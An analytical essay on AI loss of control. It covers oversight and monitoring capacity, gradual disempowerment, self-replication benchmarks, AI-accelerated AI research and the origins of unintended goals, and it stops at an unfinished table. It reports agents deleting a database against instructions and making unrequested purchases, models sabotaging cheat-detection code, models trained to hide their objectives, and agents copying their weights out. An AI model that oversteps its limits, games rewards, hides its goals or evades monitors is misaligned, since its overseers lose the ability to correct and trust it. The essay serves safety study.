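The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* set a higher bar, under which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 edition also describes a system beyond anyone's control, but treats regaining control as expensive or even impossible. That wording seems to allow for a crisis that people eventually end. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that, according to the report, such scenarios may occur if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

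Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classified loss of control by degree. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They rated each scenario for severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then defined three categories. A deviation does limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

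Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started from the $1 billion threshold that an American government assessment of national risks set for cyberattacks on data, and adjusted it for inflation. Their twelve scenarios don't help to set the line, because even the least damaging would cost about $30 billion. A line at $100 million, which the same assessment used for floods and earthquakes, would have sorted all twelve the same way.

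Stix and colleagues lacked separate data on severity and persistence, so they used the same economic estimate to rate both, and their scenarios differ only in cost. The scheme therefore has no good place for something that does little damage but that nobody can stop, such as the agent selling weather forecasts. It seems to be a deviation because it does little damage, but deviations are supposed to be easy to contain.

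*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence services use to watch for approaching threats. Its seven warning signs include deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation, and it grades the danger mainly by how widely such signs appear. At level 0 there are no signs. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree. Level 3 means consistent patterns across several deployments, and level 4 means widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm. At level 5 control mechanisms have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

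These levels warn of danger, whereas Stix's categories are closer to an assessment of damage. A fault that costs each of ten thousand firms a small sum could reach level 3 or 4 and still be a deviation in Stix's categories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now, but the evidence they collected includes signs in real use, which rules out levels 0 and 1.

Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the European code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation, along with a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had only asked it to find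 the cheapest option. They argue that the code's drafters can't have meant to include such cases, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the European market.

The table applies the definitions to this incident and three other cases. The second case is a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and people recover it slowly.

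| Case | Chin and colleagues | European code | Stix and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a database | Some control lost, by the company | Yes, read literally | Deviation | Level 2, if isolated | No |
| AI locks people out of hospitals and ports | Lost, by nearly everyone affected | Yes | Bounded | Level 5 | Yes |
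| Harmless agent that nobody can stop | Little or none lost | Yes | No clear place | Depends on what its makers authorised | Yes |
| AI-written papers swamp a journal | Lost, by the journal | No | Not covered | No warning sign needed | No |

Some of these entries are open to argument. "Measurable harm" is among the marks of level 4, and a deleted database is measurable harm, so someone could place an isolated deletion two levels higher. The larger disagreement is over what the threshold is for. Setting it at $1.4 billion keeps officials from raising the alarm every time a chatbot misbehaves, but it also excludes small failures that might warn of large ones. Stix and colleagues themselves compare these small failures to canaries in a coal mine.

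### Delegation and the power to take it back

None of these definitions makes autonomy by itself a loss of control, and there is a good argument that it isn't one. People often hand over decisions and still get what they want. In Chin and colleagues' example, a shepherd with a dog can't direct each sheep but can still move the flock. A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers. Giving up control of details can even increase control over the result, because people solving a hard problem do worse when a manager dictates every step. By the same reasoning, an owner who lets an agent choose its own means for a week hasn't lost control, provided the owner can take the decisions back.

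Whether autonomy becomes a loss of control depends on that condition. To meet it, the owner needs a working off switch and must also be able to see that something is wrong, act before the damage happens, and cope with the consequences of stopping the system.

It is hard for an overseer to see what an agent is doing when the agent supplies most of the information about its own work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which this text did not always include what had led to the answer. Even a complete record may be too long to read.

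Suppose a company runs a thousand agents that each take 120 actions an hour, and employs ten reviewers who can each read 60 actions an hour. Together, the reviewers can read 600 of the 120,000 actions taken each hour, or 0.5%.

actions taken per hour = 1,000 × 120 = 120,000

actions read per hour = 10 × 60 = 600

share read = 600 ÷ 120,000 = 0.5 per cent

If the reviewers choose at random, they have a one in 200 chance of seeing any particular harmful action. Even if everything one agent does is harmful, about 70 minutes pass before they have an even chance of having read one of its actions. If the company then needs two hours to stop the agents, they take another 240,000 actions. Inside Privacy reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same worry, that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

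The company could hire more people, but it would need 2,000 reviewers, two for every agent, to read everything. It could make the agents wait for approval, but each agent could then act only once every 100 minutes, and the company would lose nearly all of their speed. Or it could have another program read all 120,000 actions and pass the 600 most suspicious to the reviewers. If 100 actions an hour are harmful and the program finds 90 of them, the reviewers still never see the other ten, and the company now has to worry about what the program tends to miss.

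A better option is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. Perhaps one in 200 is irreversible, such as a payment, a permanent deletion or a message to an outsider. Ten people could review those 600 actions an hour before they happen, while the rest go ahead without review. Most of the 240,000 actions taken during a two-hour delay could then be undone. This depends on sorting the actions correctly in advance, and a series of steps that each look reversible can still have a permanent result, as when one agent copies a password into a shared file and another uses it. Still, the number of reviewers needed depends on the number of irreversible actions, which may be far smaller than the total.

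An owner can see a problem in good time and still leave a system running because stopping it would do too much harm. For example, a hospital group might use agents to schedule all its operations, and its director might suspect a fault that harms about one patient a week. Switching the agents off for a week would mean cancelling 3,000 operations, so she leaves them on, and next week she faces the same choice. Each decision may be right, yet the off switch no longer protects patients from the fault. She still controls whether operations take place at all, but she has lost control over whether they are free of this error.

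An easier way to stop using the AI, such as keeping enough trained schedulers on staff, would restore control. The payments company Klarna had a milder version of this problem. Chin and colleagues recount that in 2024 it reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and then shrank its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring people again. Klarna could still reverse its decision, presumably because people with the right skills were still available. A company may not be able to do so if it waits until those people have left the occupation.

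No level of autonomy therefore marks the point where delegation becomes a loss of control. Morris's worm followed fixed rules and still escaped its author's control. An agent with wide discretion may stay under control for years if its owner checks the right things and keeps an alternative ready. This assumes that the agent doesn't work against its owner, which a capable agent might have reasons to do.

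### Losing control slowly

When people depend on an AI system, stopping it can become harder even if nobody intended that, partly because people lose skills. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. In a test on fractions, those who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the problems, against 73 per cent for people who had never had one. This is a short-term effect on individuals, who can presumably recover with practice. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or ministries, which lose skills when experienced people retire and nobody has trained their successors.

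Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will be under less pressure to serve people. Competition pushes each firm and government to replace people, and losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies that employ few people spend their profits on influencing the law. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction.

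The argument reveals a gap in the definitions of control over AI. Every off switch might work, yet no firm could use its own without losing ground to competitors that kept their systems running. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues capture this difference by distinguishing loss of control *to* AI from loss of control *of* AI. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain, though they note that a loss of control can happen too gradually for anyone to say when it occurred.

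Kulveit and his co-authors are right only to the extent that people's influence comes from being useful. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Many states that live on oil revenue depend little on taxpayers and ignore their citizens' wishes, but Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, remained a democracy. These cases suggest that laws and votes can preserve influence for people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the argument can reply that in all of them human officials, judges and police still carried out the law and could refuse to carry out a coup. Nobody has yet seen what happens to voting rights when machines do that work.

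Another objection is that people never had such control to lose, because no one steers the world economy and few people have ever had much say over the technology of their time. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for this view. They also cite Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue more theoretically that an outsider can disturb a political system or a market but can never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend that people observe how such a system works and shape its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who can do this and reliably get the desired result has imperfect but meaningful control.

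The objection does count against talk of "humanity" losing control, because humanity has no single will and has never been in control as a whole. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer the Soviet Union as a case of people losing control of something they had made, but the example is awkward because few people had much control under the tsar. People do, however, have particular powers of correction. Voters can remove a government, workers can strike, a regulator can close a plant, and a patient can ask for another doctor. Each of these works to some degree today, and people can check in ten years whether it works better or worse. If these powers weakened, that would be a real loss even if nobody had ever controlled society as a whole.

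### What no general test can decide

All these ways of keeping control depend on people watching and responding. It would be much better to know before starting a program that it will do no harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) proves that no general procedure can determine this for every program. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can determine whether every program will eventually stop.

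Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts to ten stops. Another program might check each even number above 2 until it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century without success, and nobody knows whether the program would stop. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

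A standard proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. Call it HALTS. Given the text of any program P and an input x, it always returns the right answer, "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then write another program, CONTRARY, that takes the text of a program P and does the following:

if HALTS(P, P) returns "stops", run for ever

if HALTS(P, P) returns "runs for ever", stop

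When CONTRARY is given its own text as input, it runs for ever if HALTS returns "stops" and stops if HALTS returns "runs for ever". HALTS is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so HALTS cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues carried this over to harm. Suppose someone had a procedure HARMFUL that could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Take any program P and input x, and build a new program with two steps:

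1. run P on x inside a sealed simulation, where it can affect nothing outside

2. if that run ends, open the gates of a dam above a town

The new program does harm if P stops on x, and does none if P runs forever. HARMFUL would therefore solve the halting problem by determining, for every P and x, whether P stops. So HARMFUL cannot exist either. A perfect containment procedure, which would run every harmless program and block every harmful one, is also impossible because it would have to determine which programs are harmful.

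The proof is sound, but it has less to do with superintelligence than the title suggests. It doesn't require the program to be intelligent, and it would have held for the programs of 1960. It rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. The program that counts to ten is provably harmless if it can only print numbers, and engineers prove more useful facts about aircraft and railway software.

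A checker can also avoid the theorem if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and rejects everything else. It will reject some harmless programs, but that may be acceptable where a mistake could kill people. Alternatively, developers can restrict the programs. If a program has to stop after a million steps, it is easy to tell whether it stops. Any real computer has a finite memory, so in principle one could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. This is little help in practice, because 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

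We can't prove that a neural network acting as an agent is safe, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm and because the effects of the agent's actions depend on people and machines outside the program. For example, a proof about the code can't establish whether a truthful email will ruin someone. Whether the program will halt is rarely the difficulty, since a language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces.

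The most useful guarantees are therefore about what an agent can reach, whatever it computes. Stix and colleagues recommend this approach, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A flaw in the software that enforces those permissions can undo the guarantee. If the coding agent that deleted the database had only been able to read the data, no instruction or misunderstanding could have led to the deletion, as long as the restriction held. A company that wants an agent to repair a database can't use that restriction, but it can have the agent work on a copy and let a person decide when the copy replaces the original.

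## Growth in capability and goals of a system's own

A more capable agent has a better chance of getting around restrictions on what it can reach, but only if it tries, and whether it tries depends on its goals. Researchers can measure an agent's capability much better than its goals.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. People with relevant expertise first do the tasks, most of which are in software, and METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 per cent horizon. Both horizons are based on the time a person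 would need, and the agent may be much faster.

The curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

Here k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours succeeds at four-fifths of 4-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a fifth of 64-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. This is why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent bar does not address reliability at all. Employers should take that objection seriously, but it is less reassuring about an agent that is trying to break out of a closed environment, because that agent needs to succeed only once and can keep trying unless a failure alerts somebody.

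METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

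METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

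How much this means outside the tests is in dispute. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program scored all the original tasks automatically, none involved working with or against other agents, and few penalised mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human experts too small and too biased to support the comparison. METR's new tasks partly address the first complaint, and the agents did badly on those that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

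Data from real work gives much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work would therefore be two or three hours, against about forty hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that the benchmarks badly mislead people about present abilities and future growth.

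He is probably right about present abilities, at least for messy work inside a company. The figures are weaker evidence about growth, because staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Even so, the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

### Whether an agent could copy itself

An agent would need particular skills to keep itself running against its owner's wishes, and a long task horizon does not show that it has them. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests these skills with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover the steps an agent has to take to spread, which are obtaining money and computing power, copying its own weights out of the developer's computers, installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running there.

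The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass financial and cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

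Allowing ten attempts makes the task much easier, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 5 per cent for models of 2023 and about 60 per cent for the best models of 2025. A model that has every skill separately may still fail to use them in sequence. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. But the need to complete several steps gives little protection against thousands of agents, or against one that can retry failed steps. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those the institute tested.

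In all these tests, researchers told the model what to do, so the results show whether a model could copy itself when asked, but not whether it would do so unasked.

### AI's share of AI research

Copying an AI agent produces more agents of the same quality, but making better ones takes research, and AI now does part of that research. At OpenAI, how much AI contributes varies greatly with the kind of work. The company's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), post-training and safety researchers told the company that people had come up with all of their main ideas for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2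 Astra. Pre-training researchers said they had worked out some of theirs with an agent.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more research, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

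METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of a standard capability index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and its best guess was that about 80 per cent of it came from the use of AI.

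That last number is the least reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself calls it very uncertain, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

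Even with these doubts, the finding has a practical consequence. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had committed to have stronger security and closer monitoring in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August the company stated that its models had not reached that point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks from her reading of the report that they have.

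### Recursive self-improvement

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results may speed it up further. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

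Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Assume that AI does all the research and that a system twice as capable does it twice as fast. One doubling of capability takes 1/r doublings of total effort, so each needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The system doing the research is also twice as fast each time. This gives

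time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, successive doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, and all the doublings together, however many there are, take less than 41 months. No physical system can double without limit, so r would have to fall at some point, but a great deal of progress could come first. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Good's argument works only if r is above 1, and he gave no reason to think it is.

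The intervals matter for control because people need time to examine each new system. Suppose a developer needs nine months to test a model thoroughly. With r at 2, the developer could finish testing within the first interval, but in the second, the next model would arrive before testing was complete.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI progress is to the point where it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In recent years, the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency, which corresponds to an r of about 1. But AI still does only part of the research, so whether progress would keep accelerating also depends on how much research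 effort rises when AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research therefore sustains itself if another 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers had estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If AI had added nothing to their productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it doubled twice over 16 points, or once every 8 points. Each point then raised productivity by about 9 per cent, a little over half the rate required to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers' estimate is too high, which would make the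 loop even weaker, but also that the gain from each point has been rising.

The newer data from Anthropic fits that rise but doesn't prove it. The self-reported productivity gain doubled within a few months, from about 6 times to about 12. The loop would have passed the threshold if the newer models were less than about 4.5 points better and if productivity in the polls meant research effort. Neither condition can be assumed. For example, people who feel 12 times as productive at their own tasks may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

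A doubled rate of progress does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. This can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the ratio is below 1.

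Some evidence suggests that agents still run out of good ideas quickly. METR gave six models a public challenge in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further gain of one per cent took people about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. Agents that could spend up to $10,000 per attempt gained 1.5 per cent at best. They were cheaper than people for small gains and more expensive for large ones. The models predated GPT-6, and the task had little room left for improvement.

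Other inputs could also slow the loop. Experiments need computing power, and faster thinking does not supply it. Faster hardware, including quantum hardware if it proved useful for AI, would help, but it would come from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. In narrow acceleration, agents might rapidly get better at the checkable work that improves their own algorithms while remaining poor at everything else, as METR's results on judgement suggest. That would still matter for control, because breaking into computers is also checkable work.

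The public evidence therefore indicates that the feedback loop exists and is getting stronger, but it does not yet show that the loop would run without growing inputs from people. The loop also does not determine what goals the resulting systems pursue.

### When a machine has a goal

People readily talk about what a machine wants, and this sometimes helps them predict what it will do. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. One can work out the physics of its parts, assume that it works as its designer intended, or treat it as a rational agent, asking what it would believe and want and expecting it to act on that. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing, despite knowing nothing about the electrons in its chips and little about its code. In Dennett's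 view, a system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

His account makes goals a matter of degree. An observer can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but this does not help them predict anything they could not work out from the wiring diagram. Critics object that a machine does not have a goal just because an observer finds it useful to describe it that way. This objection matters less for questions of control than it might seem, because an operator mainly needs to know what the machine will do when circumstances change.

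In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To test a mouse that always turns right at a fork, where there is cheese, an experimenter can move the cheese to the left and let the mouse learn about the change. If the mouse then goes left, the cheese was part of the reason for its behaviour. A river that flows to the right is not an agent by this test, because it will keep flowing that way wherever the cheese is. For a neural network, the result can depend on whether the experimenter allows further training. A network with fixed weights may carry on as before, even if training under the new conditions would have changed its behaviour.

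*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a measure of how strongly behaviour points to a goal. It is based on how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For example, a mouse at a fork can turn left or right, and one direction leads to cheese. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half. If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, assuming that it wants cheese improves the prediction by 1 bit per choice. If it goes there three times in four, the gain is only 0.19 bits, and if it goes there half the time, there is no gain. As long as the cheese stays on the right, the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that turns right out of habit.

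In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. The tasks included building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights the models first had to measure. The researchers also tested the necessary skills separately to work out how tall a tower each model could have built if it had fully used them. Most models fell short of that height. A low score on an assigned task therefore does not show by itself whether a system lacked the ability or did not fully use it.

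None of these measures shows where a goal came from. An agent that repairs a program because its user asked has an assigned goal. If training has also made it try to pass a test whether or not the program works, it also has an unintended goal. Showing that a system chose a goal itself would require evidence of how it came to adopt that goal.

### How training can produce an unintended goal

The standard demonstration of an unintended goal uses the video game CoinRun. A character runs and jumps from left to right past monsters and other hazards, and in the original game a coin lies at the far end of every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that earned a reward only by reaching the coin. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to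 the end of the level.

The reward was not mistaken, since the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that. But on every training level,

reward for reaching the coin = reward for reaching the end of the level

Training changes weights only in response to differences in reward. An agent pursuing the coin would have earned the same reward as one pursuing the end of the level, so nothing in the training favoured pursuing the coin. Which goal the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to learn. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much rarer because the two goals now earned different rewards.

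The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but the purpose its makers had in mind did not. A system that had lost its skill as well would have bumped into a monster and stopped. The finding is important whether running right is called a goal or a habit. For such a small network, a sceptic can fairly call it a habit and say that the word "goal" adds little.

Language models present a harder case because they learn from text about almost everything, including people's motives. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They report that about 20 per cent of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were then malicious, including some that said AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed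 code for a class on computer security, although the code was the same. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, and applied it to unrelated questions.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat in programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks where such cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on unrelated tests, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of this spread, even though the model kept cheating.

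Both experiments show that training a model for something narrow can produce a broad and harmful tendency, and that what the model learns depends on how the context frames the behaviour. They don't show a system with one stable goal, since a model that is malicious in a fifth of its answers seems to be switching between roles. Because the researchers set up the conditions on purpose, the results are weak evidence of how often such tendencies arise by accident.

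Developers can sometimes find such a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

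### Whether intelligence constrains goals

According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system would not necessarily lose its unintended goals as it became more intelligent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he claims that a system's intelligence places almost no limit in principle on what its final goal can be, whether the system is dull or brilliant. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He sees no point at which better planning would force a machine to give up a trivial or terrible aim. For example, a chess program that plays to lose needs the same search as one that plays to win, with the sign of the score reversed.

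Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Training makes some far more likely than others. A language model learns about human values and chemistry from the same text, but Bostrom claims that knowing about those values does not compel the model to act on them.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the usual argument for existential danger from AI uses the orthogonality thesis illegitimately, because it changes the meaning of "intelligence" between its two premises. The argument also needs machines to surpass people in general intelligence, in a way that might let them take control of the future from humans. People with general intelligence can examine their goals and ask whether they are worth having. If superintelligent machines can do so too,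 there is no obvious reason to expect them to keep a foolish goal. If they can only find means to given ends, orthogonality holds, but it is unclear that they would surpass people in the way the argument requires.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied that the argument still holds despite the distinction. Two points support him. First, planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers all involve finding means to ends, and a machine that far outdid people at these would be dangerous even if it never questioned its goal. Second, being able to examine a goal does not guarantee changing it. A tobacco executive may understand every argument against selling cigarettes, admit that the arguments are good, and still keep selling them.

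The reply is weaker if moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent being that grasps them must be motivated by them. Philosophers disagree about both claims. Relying on this possibility would be unwise, since a machine could become dangerous long before it was intelligent enough to grasp such truths. But Müller and Cannon are right that nobody has shown how a machine with general intelligence would treat its goals, and the account of agents that protect a fixed goal depends on an unproven assumption about this.

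### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, think that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power. Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goals come from somewhere else. Zador and LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want status and power because their ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and those with such drives left more descendants. Intelligence and these drives seem to belong together because they evolved in the same animals, but the most intelligent people are seldom the ones who most want power. In their view, machines have no such ancestry. Their makers build them for a purpose and can test them before entrusting them with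 anything important, and the ability to fold proteins or prove theorems does not bring with it a desire to rule people.

This is a good answer to the claim that a machine will want to dominate simply because it is intelligent. It does not contradict Bostrom, because Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence does not supply a system's goals, the danger depends on what does, and Pinker and LeCun have the designer in mind. But the designers of the CoinRun agent did not choose the goal it learned, and language models learn from text written by humans, whom evolution made ambitious. The people who tell agents to survive and earn money are also giving them a goal that evolution did not supply.

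Pinker also argues that a machine brilliant enough to transform the world would not be so stupid as to misunderstand what people want from it. This rebuts stories in which a machine ruins the world by taking an instruction too literally, but it doesn't apply to a machine that understands the instruction and pursues something else, as a salesman may know which product would suit a customer and sell him another. The evolutionary argument also doesn't apply to a machine that seeks power only as a means to some other goal.

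### Capability and goals together

The grid below sorts systems by capability and by whether they pursue an unintended goal. The bottom-right example relies on one commentator's impression. In late November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, but was poor at working out what the user wanted.

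| | Pursues what people intended | Pursues an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
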